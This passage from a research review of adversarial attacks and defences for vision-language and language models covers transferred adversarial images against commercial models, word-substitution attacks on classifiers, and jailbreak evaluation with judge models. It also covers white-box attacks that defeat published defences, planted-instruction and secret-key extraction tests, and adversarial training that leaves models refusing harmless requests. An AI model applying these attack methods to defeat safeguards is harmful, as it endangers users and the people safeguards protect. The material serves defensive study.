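|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | ImageNet, after ordinary CLIP training | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | web images with text, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
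| AdvXLCLIP-L | web images with text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

Among the robust encoders, the one trained only on ImageNet performed worst, with and without an attack. Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial pre-training on images paired with text is the critical factor and that scale on images alone isn't enough. Their results support the first claim well but not the second, because every image-only encoder in the study was trained on ImageNet, which is small by present standards. Testing the second claim properly would require an encoder trained adversarially on billions of images without captions.

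In the last two rows, AdvXL-G is the larger network and had extra adversarial training on ImageNet, yet it does worse than AdvXLCLIP-L on every measure. Its clean accuracy on TextVQA is 22.6 per cent, compared with 39.0 for AdvXLCLIP-L. ImageNet's labels don't train a network to read words in a picture, so further training on them may well erode that ability.

The results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. The table uses a series of attacks that try to suppress several different correct answers, then retry the pictures on which earlier attacks failed. Under a single attack at the same budget, FARE's caption score is 39.0 instead of 13.0, and the undefended LLaVA appears to keep 26 per cent accuracy on VQAv2 instead of zero.

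Adversarial tuning of the whole model works only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues applied it to a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under attack stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues had earlier seen the same combination collapse. With the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, the tuning raised question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9 to 30.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 51.9 to 49.4 per cent.

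Another defence, which takes less compute, adds random noise to each picture before the model processes it. This raised the ordinary LLaVA's scores from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even against an attacker who averaged over the noise. Malik and colleagues say the gain does not extend to fully white-box attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Transfer to models with hidden weights

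An attacker who doesn't have the weights of a GPT, Claude or Gemini model can't compute its gradients, but can still use public encoders to make an adversarial image that may also fool the model. Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers in this way.

Adversarial images made for one multimodal model work well against another when both use the same image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues made images to fool OpenFlamingo and showed them to LLaVA, which has a different language model but the same CLIP encoder. LLaVA's COCO caption score was 25.5 on these images, compared with 115.5 on unaltered ones. With a FARE encoder in place of CLIP, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same adversarial images, so they no longer had an effect.

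Commercial models are harder to attack, and several older attacks almost always fail on them. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.0 per cent for four of these attacks on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, under a strict definition of success. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition and still reports success rates below 1 per cent for two older attacks.

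When an attack on a multimodal model fails, that is better evidence of a weak attack than of a robust model. Jia and colleagues try to make a model describe one picture when it is shown another. They use 1,000 pairs of pictures and change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their attack alters the first picture so that five public encoders represent it much like the target, both as a whole and in its parts. GPT-4o then rates the similarity of the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as success. On GPT-5.4, the new attack succeeded on 67.2 per cent of the pairs, while an older attack called AnyAttack succeeded on 0.5 per cent with the same pairs and pixel limit.

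In August 2026, they repeated the test on newer models. The table sets three of these beside earlier models from the same companies.

| Company | Earlier model | Success, per cent | Newer model | Success, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 69.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2 |

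Two of the newer models are slightly harder to fool and one is slightly easier. With a different attack, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) found success rates of 69.2 per cent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 per cent on Claude 4.7. Neither study gives much reason to think that ordinary progress in multimodal models is solving the problem. The exact rates may change because companies update hosted models, which can alter their outputs, as *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) points out.

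A budget of 16/255 is twice the usual limit for small pictures and four times the usual limit for ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues think an attentive viewer could notice a change of 4/255, so it is doubtful that changes of 16/255 are imperceptible. Smaller changes can also transfer. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) mostly kept to 8/255 and used only projected gradient descent on public CLIP encoders, to find out what an attacker could do without new methods.

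One study altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that the encoders would match them to the words "fake news", then asked six models, five times per photograph, whether the event was real. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the event fake every time, Grok 4.2 in 97.5 per cent of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5 per cent. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were only eight photographs, but all of them gave the wrong answer at least some of the time.

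Attackers can make a model misidentify an image more easily than they can make it give a specific wrong answer. In 90 trials with photographs of celebrities, four models failed to name the right person in 84 to 96 per cent of cases but named the attacker's choice in only 22 to 54 per cent. Pictures with prominent writing are also harder to disguise, probably because the models read the words. For a photograph of a medicine box, Zhang and colleagues had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255. Five of six models then said that a drug that causes birth defects was safe to take in pregnancy, while the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised the drug and gave the correct warning.

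Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which images meant to override a model's safety training or carry hidden instructions transferred unreliably, whereas images that cause misrecognition transferred consistently. They suggest that different models share much of their low-level perception. Misrecognition is sometimes enough to defeat a safeguard, because training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help when it fails to recognise what an image shows. Three image-generating models refused to edit any of ten explicit pictures. After a black-box attacker altered the pictures within the pixel budget, the models accepted between 70 and 100 per cent of the altered versions, depending on the model and the disguise.

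Cleaning an image before giving it to the model offers some protection. Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods on 100 pairs. On average, attacks succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time with no defence, 80.3 per cent with JPEG compression, and 58.7 per cent with the best method, a network trained to remove adversarial changes.

Robust encoders do much better against transferred images. McDonald and colleagues used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 adversarial images that another team made in 2023 to fool Google's Bard, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Qwen2.5-VL, an undefended model with 72 billion parameters, classified 57 per cent of the unaltered images correctly and 13 per cent of the altered ones. Delta2 classified 62 per cent of both sets correctly, but it chose from only 30 answers, while Qwen chose from 1,000. LLaVA with FARE, which also chose from 30, fell only from 61.5 to 56 per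 cent, even though its training budget was an eighth as large as the attack's. Attack-Bard is older than FARE, so it does not test how the model would perform if an attacker knew about the defence and built images using FARE's public weights.

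## Adversarial text given to language models

An attacker who can send a language model only text cannot make the tiny changes that work on images. The smallest edit replaces, adds or removes a character, and a reader can usually see it. This makes adversarial examples harder to search for and less clearly defined.

### Searching among tokens

A language model turns each token into a vector before processing it, and a white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. The gradient predicts how the loss will change if the vector moves very slightly. But the attacker can only use vectors that belong to real tokens, and the nearest one may be too far away for the prediction to hold. The attacker can therefore use the gradient to choose which tokens to try but, unlike with images, can't follow it in small steps to a good one.

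An attacker who can add any 20 tokens to a prompt cannot try every combination. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000²⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁰².

Chen and colleagues measured how much gradients help in a search for text that makes a language model answer harmful requests. The target was Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, behind a filter that rejects unnatural text. With the same number of steps, the search succeeded on 88.0 per cent of requests without gradients and 42.7 per cent with them. The second figure is very rough because it averages three runs that ranged from 4 to 82 per cent. Still, the result gives no evidence that gradients are as dependable a guide for text as they are for pictures.

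A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Chen and colleagues also ran six attacks on Llama-3-8B without any defence, and the model still refused between 0 and 86 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the attack. With image classifiers, testers can detect a weak attack because a competent one reduces an undefended classifier's robust accuracy to about zero. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that this check doesn't work for language models, because automatic attacks often fail on undefended models even with no limit on the input, and people who write attacks by hand still do better.

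### Text classifiers

Text classification is the closest counterpart to image classification, because each text has a correct label. For example, a film review is positive or negative, and an attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's answer without changing the review's meaning.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapted for classification. Their black-box attack replaced words with near-synonyms and used only BERT's labels and confidence scores. On five data sets, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0–97.8 per cent to 6.6–19.3 per cent. The attack changed 6–22 per cent of the words, which was about 13 words per review in one set of film reviews averaging 215 words.

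*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) reported that changing fewer than 10 per cent of the words reduced average accuracy to below 10 per cent. Reviews needed especially few changes, apparently because BERT, unlike people, based its decision on a handful of words in a long text. Image classifiers that rely on fragile features have a similar weakness. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most of the successful attacks on three misinformation classifiers replaced only one word.

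All these results assume that the correct label stays the same when a text is altered. Researchers usually try to ensure this by requiring a minimum similarity to the original, but *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) argues that there is no easy way to choose a minimum that guarantees it. For example, nobody can say how many words of a real news report can be replaced before it stops being credible. The study therefore scores each successful attack by multiplying the altered text's similarity to the original in meaning by its similarity in spelling, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

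Attacks with similar success rates can differ greatly in how much of the original text they preserve. An attack that paraphrased whole news articles changed the classifiers' decisions in 82 per cent of cases, but its average similarity to the originals was 0.09 in meaning and 0.02 in spelling, so it had largely replaced the articles with different text. An attack that swapped individual words changed 90 per cent of decisions, with similarities of 0.63 in meaning and 0.97 in spelling. In the same study, the larger and more accurate Gemma models were no less vulnerable than BERT.

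Attacks can also succeed more often because they have looser limits on changes to the text. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), a new attack reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8 to 5.8 per cent, while an older attack reduced it to 27.6 per cent. The new attack changed nearly twice as many words and set no minimum for similarity of meaning, so some of the additional errors may be texts whose correct label had changed.

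General-purpose language models can also classify text when prompted. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) took texts that GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B had classified correctly and counted how many an attacker could alter to make the models misclassify them. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of an earlier attack, which makes simple edits such as typos and synonyms, and an adaptive attack, which rewrites the text in response to the classifier's answers.

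| Task | GPT-4o, simple edits | GPT-4o, adaptive | Llama-3-70B, simple edits | Llama-3-70B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 1.0 | 51.5 | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| Spam, second data set | 0.0 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 61.3 |
| Hate speech | 0.0 | 96.8 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| Toxic comments | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 |
| Fake news | 1.2 | 65.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The adaptive attack fooled both models about half the time or more, and it required only the labels they output. Testing with the simple edits alone would have made both models look robust.

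The adaptive rates may be too high, however, because a language model checked whether each rewritten text kept its original meaning. Sultana and colleagues found that this check could fail. In a simpler version of the attack, many of the messages that fooled Llama-3-70B were short fragments of the originals, yet the model rated them as very similar. A spam message without its sales pitch may no longer be spam, so the classifier may have been right to let it through.

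### Attacks without a limit

In most safety tests, the attacker tries to get a harmful answer from a model whose developers trained it to refuse. The perturbation budget, which is meant to keep the correct label from changing, then loses its purpose, because usable instructions for building a weapon are a wrong answer to any prompt. If H(y) is 1 when an answer y is harmful and 0 otherwise, the worst case is

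max H(f(p)), over all texts p that the model accepts.

This formula has no original input x and no distance ε. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain that researchers therefore lack a common standard. Two attacks on an image classifier can be compared when both are limited to 8/255, but attacks that may use any text share no such limit. It is also unclear which attacks should count, since a model that repeats harmful text the attacker typed in reveals nothing new.

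Attackers may also have more power over the model. Someone who has the weights of an open model can retrain it until it stops refusing. Retraining an image classifier would be pointless, since it would only make the attacker's own copy inaccurate. But an attacker who wants harmful information from a language model can get it from their own retrained copy, and doesn't care whether that copy is still good at other tasks.

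Researchers can set an artificial limit on changes to the text, as Chen and colleagues did by allowing 20 added tokens. This makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't keep the meaning fixed. Twenty tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless question about why the request is dangerous, and a safety classifier would then be correct to label the prompt "harmless".

Changing a few tokens can be enough to make a harmful request harmless. Chen and colleagues define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information must be removed so that a request is no longer harmful. If the harm depends on both an action and a target, with one token for each, K is 2. The label "harmful" can stay correct under all possible changes only if at most K − 1 tokens change. By the researchers' own annotation, K averages about 3.1 for the 50 requests they tested. For a typical request in this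 set, changing three or four tokens can therefore change the correct label.

### Deciding what counts as harmful

Measuring an attack's success rate requires deciding whether each of thousands of answers is harmful. Early studies searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals. Most studies now use a judge model, a language model that rates each answer for harm.

Judge models introduce errors of their own. Rando and colleagues note that many count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence can also get a nearly perfect score by filtering answers with a model similar to the judge, because the judge tends to miss the same harmful answers as the filter. Attackers can also target the judge itself. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to such attacks depends heavily on the model used and the wording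 of its instructions.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge models with people on 6,642 answers that four open models gave to attackers. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. One judge correctly classified about 45 per cent of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to requests in their original wording, and about 58 per cent of those from a larger Gemma model. Making a judge stricter or more lenient wouldn't have helped much. Another judge gave a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one between 48 and 64 per cent of the time, depending on the attack.

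These figures describe hard cases, because people labelled only answers that a fifth judge had already called harmful. That left out most of the plain refusals, which judges get right. The study is directly relevant to reported successes, since those are also answers that a judge has called harmful, but it doesn't show how accurate judges are on all answers or how often they overlook harm.

False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and an attack collects 10,000 answers to each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. The attack will then appear to succeed on more than 99.99 per cent of requests, even if every answer is harmless.

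One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate by the usual count but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. This correction is too severe when a request has several flagged answers, because one truly harmful answer is enough for the attacker. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

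Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. Average accuracy was 70 per cent on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, and even that is probably too high, because the researchers chose those requests by the accuracy they were measuring.

The human labels in this study also have limits, because people counted an answer as harmful if the model complied with the request, even if the instructions wouldn't work. Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts find it hard to tell whether dangerous instructions are usable. A success rate based on such labels measures how often the model complies, which may be much more often than it actually helps someone planning harm.

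### Defences under white-box attack

Chen and colleagues tested how well published defences work when the attacker knows about them. They used 50 harmful requests and three open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and allowed the attacker to add up to 20 tokens. In the black-box test, the attacker prepared the added text on the undefended model, then tried it on the defended one. In the white-box test, the attacker prepared it on the complete defended system. The table shows the percentage of requests the models still refused under the researchers' own attack, with the range across the three models.

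| Defence | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that rejects unnatural text | 70–100 | 0 |
| Examples of refusals added to the prompt | 94–100 | 0 |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 86–100 | 0 |
| Optimised protective text added to the prompt | 86–100 | 0–2 |
| Random replacement of tokens | 92–100 | 82–86 |
| Random masking of tokens | 86–100 | 80–88 |
| Random changes to characters | not tested | 62–68 |

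The first four defences are deterministic, meaning they treat the same prompt the same way every time. Like many early defences for image classifiers, they seemed effective in the weaker test but stopped almost no attacks in the stronger one.

The results also show that a tester can easily miss such a failure. Against the filter on Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded on 88.0 per cent of requests when the search took the whole system into account, but on only 8.0 per cent when the search ignored the filter. A small mismatch between the text used in the search and the text used in the final test reduced the rate to 9.3 per cent. Running the search for up to five times as many steps raised the success rate from 88.0 to 99.3 per cent. A robustness figure for a language model therefore means little unless the tester attacked the complete system and reports how long the search ran.

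The zeros in the table may understate robustness. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so a nonsensical answer counted as a successful attack. Some of the recorded successes may therefore not be real, and only real ones set an upper bound on robustness. The sample is also small. A defence that fails on all 50 requests could still hold on up to about 6 per cent of similar ones.

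By contrast, the three randomized defences' scores of 62 to 88 per cent are probably much too high. Chen and colleagues call them loose upper bounds, because randomness can obstruct the search for adversarial text.

Another result from the black-box tests supports this view. With random token replacement as a defence, Vicuna-7B, one of the three models, refused 82 per cent of requests in the white-box test but only 16 per cent under a simpler black-box attack that wasn't restricted to 20 tokens. It refused 66 per cent under the simpler attack without the defence, so here the defence made the model much less safe. Only a certificate could give a lower bound on robustness.

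### Whether research can make progress

Rando and colleagues conclude that the problem of adversarial attacks and defences is harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. They warn that another decade of work may produce little progress. The problem remains largely unsolved even for image classifiers, where the goal is clear and there is a fixed limit on how much an attacker can change an image. Adversarial training has had some success with image classifiers because researchers can specify which changes are allowed and search them efficiently. Developers of language models can do neither, so they mostly train against attacks they already know.

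Unreliable judges are one difficulty in evaluation. Another is that a model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so a test of a defence must also measure what the model can still do across an open-ended range of tasks. Unannounced updates to commercial models can also make an experiment impossible to repeat.

Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards, are hard to prevent because the same knowledge can take many forms and an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. They are replying to the possible objection that preventing jailbreaks is easier than making an image classifier robust, since a language model only has to avoid certain answers in every context, while a classifier must say "cat" for some pictures and not for others.

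They take more seriously the claim that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and accept that it may be true in general. But they think developers have improved the average case and barely improved the worst case. The worst case matters more as models become more capable, because a single successful attack, even a rare one, can do more damage.

Schwinn and colleagues independently identified many of the same problems in 2025 but were more hopeful about a remedy. They propose studying narrower problems in which success is easy to measure. For example, developers could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden text. An attack succeeds if the model reveals the key, so no judge is needed. The researchers also know in advance that a successful input exists, so a failed search shows that the attack is weak. Rando and colleagues likewise recommend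 formal, well-defined problems for research aimed at scientific understanding, so the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that solving a narrow problem doesn't necessarily make real systems safer. Progress on getting models to protect a secret key might be little evidence of how they respond when someone tries to persuade or deceive them, just as resistance to small pixel changes doesn't protect an image classifier against fog.

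Commercial systems also seldom rely on the model alone. They may check the prompt, check the answer and monitor accounts for suspicious activity, and an attacker has to get past every layer. Schwinn and colleagues see an opportunity for a second system to detect harm by inspecting the answer, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label, which gives such a system nothing to inspect. Rando and colleagues agree that layered safeguards protect users, but warn that complex and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

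Neither paper measures how many more queries or how much more money an attacker needs because of the safeguards. In other studies, Jin and colleagues needed an average of between 166 and 4,403 queries per text to attack BERT, depending on the data set, and Sultana and colleagues spent about seven US cents per text on GPT-4o. Similar figures for a commercial system with and without each safeguard would show how much protection each one adds.

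## Whether scale, adversarial training and longer reasoning help

Rando and colleagues doubt that developers have done much to improve worst-case robustness. Researchers have tested three possible remedies: larger models with more training data, training on adversarial inputs, and more time to reason before answering.

### Larger models and more data

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models into classifiers, which avoided most of the difficulty of judging harmful answers. They replaced each model's last layer with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model on 20,000 examples per task. They used two open model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The six tasks included detecting spam, deciding whether a film review is positive, and comparing the lengths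 of two words. An attacker could add 10 or 25 tokens to the text. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand, so a small model's ordinary mistakes didn't make it look less robust.

Increasing size alone did not reliably make models more robust. A white-box attack on film reviews succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were more robust at judging harmlessness but not at detecting spam.

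In a seventh task, Qwen2.5 models had to refuse harmful requests, and robustness rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues say the safety training these versions had received probably explains the trend. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which models trained with more computation tended to be less robust in jailbreak tests.

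Extra computation helps attackers much more reliably than it helps defenders. Howe and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often the longer they ran, regardless of the model's size or whether it had a defence.

They then trained the classifiers adversarially, in rounds. Each round, they attacked some of the training texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of original and attacked texts. Five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 on several tasks. Accuracy on unattacked texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers usually lose some. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, but more computation in total.

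To compare the two sides, the researchers measured the computation D that a defender spends on adversarial training and the computation A that an attacker then needs to succeed 2 per cent of the time. On the spam task, the trend has the form

A = c · D^s,

with s below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the computation spent on defence would raise the attacker's by only 41 per cent. The exponent is even less favourable to the defender when the attack differs from the one used in training.

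The curves for larger models lie higher, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if models keep growing, though this extrapolates a long way from results on a spam filter. The evidence that larger models benefit more from adversarial training is also mixed, because those that were more robust at the start kept their lead but didn't extend it. The exponent doesn't account for one advantage of the defender, who trains the model once, while an attacker using this method has to search again for each text.

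For image models, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They tested the networks on pictures with altered colours, semi-transparent patterns, blur and other corruptions, and on artistic versions of familiar objects. They used no gradients and set no limit on the size of a change, so the study says little about tiny changes chosen to fool a particular network. For x training pictures, the percentage of correctly labelled pictures that a network got wrong after the change was on average

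55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀ x.

Ten times as much data thus went with a failure rate about 3 percentage points lower. But the networks with more data were usually larger too. When Zimmerli and colleagues included the number of parameters n, they obtained

137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀ x − 12.53 · log₁₀ n.

By this formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion training pictures without enlarging the network would lower the failure rate by only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 by the simpler formula. Neither formula accounts for network design or data quality. The best network, from the DINOv2 family, was trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures and failed on 10.3 per cent of test pictures. Two SigLIP networks were trained on about 155 times as many pictures and did slightly worse.

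Scale seems to help image classifiers more when combined with adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues cite an AdvXL network with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 71 per cent under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255, about 11 points above the best network in RobustBench's tables.

### Adversarial training of language models

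Under attack, an adversarially trained classifier should keep its label, but a language model may change the wording of its answer as long as the answer stays harmless. Each training example therefore consists of a harmful request x, a safe answer y, usually a refusal, and a harmful answer z. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the objective as

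min over θ of E[ log P(z | x + δ) − log P(y | x + δ) ],

where δ is the change to the request that makes the harmful answer most likely. Training then lowers the probability of the harmful answer under attack and raises that of the refusal. Developers usually add a term that rewards good answers to ordinary requests, because otherwise the model may learn to refuse everything.

When δ consists of added tokens, finding it can take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model. R2D2, an early method of adversarial training against such tokens, reused each attack for several training steps to save computation, but it still needed a great deal.

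Xhonneux and colleagues instead change the vectors that represent the tokens. Their attack replaces token i's vector, E(vᵢ), with E(vᵢ) + δᵢ, where the length of δᵢ is at most 5 to 10 per cent of the average length of a token's vector. This lets the attack follow the gradient in small steps, as attacks on images do, and they used ten steps. The whole training took 299 times less computation than R2D2.

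An attacker who can only type text could not produce most of these vectors, so the method works only if resistance to them carries over to real text. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it does carry over for several kinds of attack. Fu and Wang (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They prove that for linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models, an upper bound on the error under attack falls as the changes to the vectors during training get larger. The proof covers only simple regression problems, so it makes the carry-over plausible in language models but does not guarantee it.

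*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a related method that attacks the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The attack adds a change of limited size to the activations, and training teaches the rest of the model to produce the safe answer anyway. Developers therefore don't need to find a prompt that triggers the harmful behaviour.

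Adversarial training can greatly reduce the success of known attacks. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, report that four kinds of attack on an undefended model, Zephyr-7B, succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time on average. Training on altered vectors reduced the average to 5 per cent, although a white-box attack still succeeded 15 per cent of the time. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59 to 56 per cent.

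The same study proposes a change to the training objective, called WARDEN. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so a few examples on which attacks still work count for little. WARDEN replaces the average with

τ · log E[exp(L/τ)],

plus a term that doesn't depend on the losses. A small τ puts most of the weight on the worst examples, while a large τ gives nearly the ordinary average. For two examples with losses of 1 and 5, the average is 3, and the formula gives 4.3 when τ is 1 and 3.02 when τ is 100. During training, the method adjusts τ automatically.

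On Mistral-7B, WARDEN reduced the average attack success rate from 10.0 to 5.6 per cent. It can also make a model refuse harmless requests. One version of Llama-3-8B resisted every attack but scored only 65 per cent on a test of 40 harmless requests. The attacks covered only 40 harmful requests, too few to rule out occasional failures.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier tests of adversarially trained models had put prompts into the model's chat format when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness, and so had missed some refusals of ordinary requests. When the team used the chat format for ordinary requests too, the model trained with R2D2 often refused them.

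### Attacks that differ from those in training

A defence against known attacks is of limited use if attackers can easily switch to others. Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers on attacks that add tokens to the end of a text. Models of all sizes also resisted a weaker attack that adds text in the same place. When the added text came 90 per cent of the way through the original, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. Similarly, Zimmerli and colleagues found that networks trained on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns coped with new shapes but not new colours.

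Adversarially trained chat models may withstand an elaborate optimised attack yet comply with a harmful request when someone rewords or translates it, according to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026).

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training is limited by the prompts it uses. Most research looks for more damaging changes to a fixed set of prompts, but a few hundred or thousand prompts can't represent everything people might write. Their method, DAT, uses a second language model to generate a more varied set of 1,600 harmful prompts, then trains on small changes to the prompts' vectors. In tests on 100 harmful behaviours, they report considerably greater robustness than with earlier methods.

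They also prove that the average worst-case loss on generated prompts differs from that on real prompts by at most 2Mη. Here M is the largest possible loss, and η measures how far the distribution of generated prompts is from the real one. The bound is useful only if η is small, and nobody can calculate η without knowing the real distribution.

### Longer reasoning

Adversarial training requires developers to anticipate the attacks. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested a defense that doesn't require this, letting two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, do more computation before answering, without training them on the attacks in the study.

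Most of their tests gave the model a clear rule. In one, it had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt, which the attacker filled with text meant to make it answer 42. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. More reasoning also reduced the attacks' success rate to zero in most tests with web pages containing an attacker's instructions. In some arithmetic tests, the success rate rose before it fell, apparently because a model needs a certain amount of computation to do what the attacker wants, such as multiplying the right answer by seven.

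White-box attackers who could choose input vectors directly did better. With no limit on the vectors' length, these attackers soon succeeded almost every time. When the vectors had to have a normal length, longer reasoning helped, but an attacker who controlled enough vectors still often succeeded.

For harmful requests, longer reasoning helped against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks but made little difference against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules, because a reworded request may no longer violate the model's policy even though the judge model still labels the answer harmful.

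In one test, 40 people attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The averages at the three levels in between were all close to 16, so the improvement wasn't steady.

Open models show much the same pattern. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them at fixed reasoning lengths between 100 and 16,000 tokens. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75 per cent of instructions planted in its input, up from 35 per cent, and kept a secret key from attackers about 80 per cent of the time, up from 60. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed; Qwen3-8B's, for example, stayed at around 70 per cent.

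Longer reasoning becomes a disadvantage when the attacker can read it. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the probability that L tokens will do so is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If each token of reasoning has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of showing signs of a successful attack, the chance that at least one does is 1 per cent over 100 tokens and 80 per cent over 16,000. Wu and colleagues searched the reasoning itself for such signs. By this measure, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 per cent as its reasoning grew longer.

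That figure may overstate the danger, because a model can mention a planted instruction while reasoning and then ignore it in the answer. But a secret key revealed in the reasoning is as useful to an attacker as one revealed in the answer. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that uses tools while it reasons may act on a planted instruction before it answers.

### Reasoning about adversarial images

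Longer reasoning helped much less against adversarial images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts pictures on Attack-Bard, the 200 images made to fool Google's Bard. McDonald and colleagues report that the attacks' success rate fell only from 46 per cent to 39 per cent at the highest level of reasoning shown. Some of these errors weren't caused by the attacks, because every wrong label counted as a successful attack and the model also mislabelled some unaltered pictures.

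Longer reasoning may not help if the vision encoder has already lost the information. In one example, an ordinary LLaVA model described an attacked photograph of a bird as an abstract picture of a person swimming. McDonald and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet such descriptions and asked it to choose labels for the pictures. When the descriptions came from a model without a robust encoder, more reasoning did not improve its performance.

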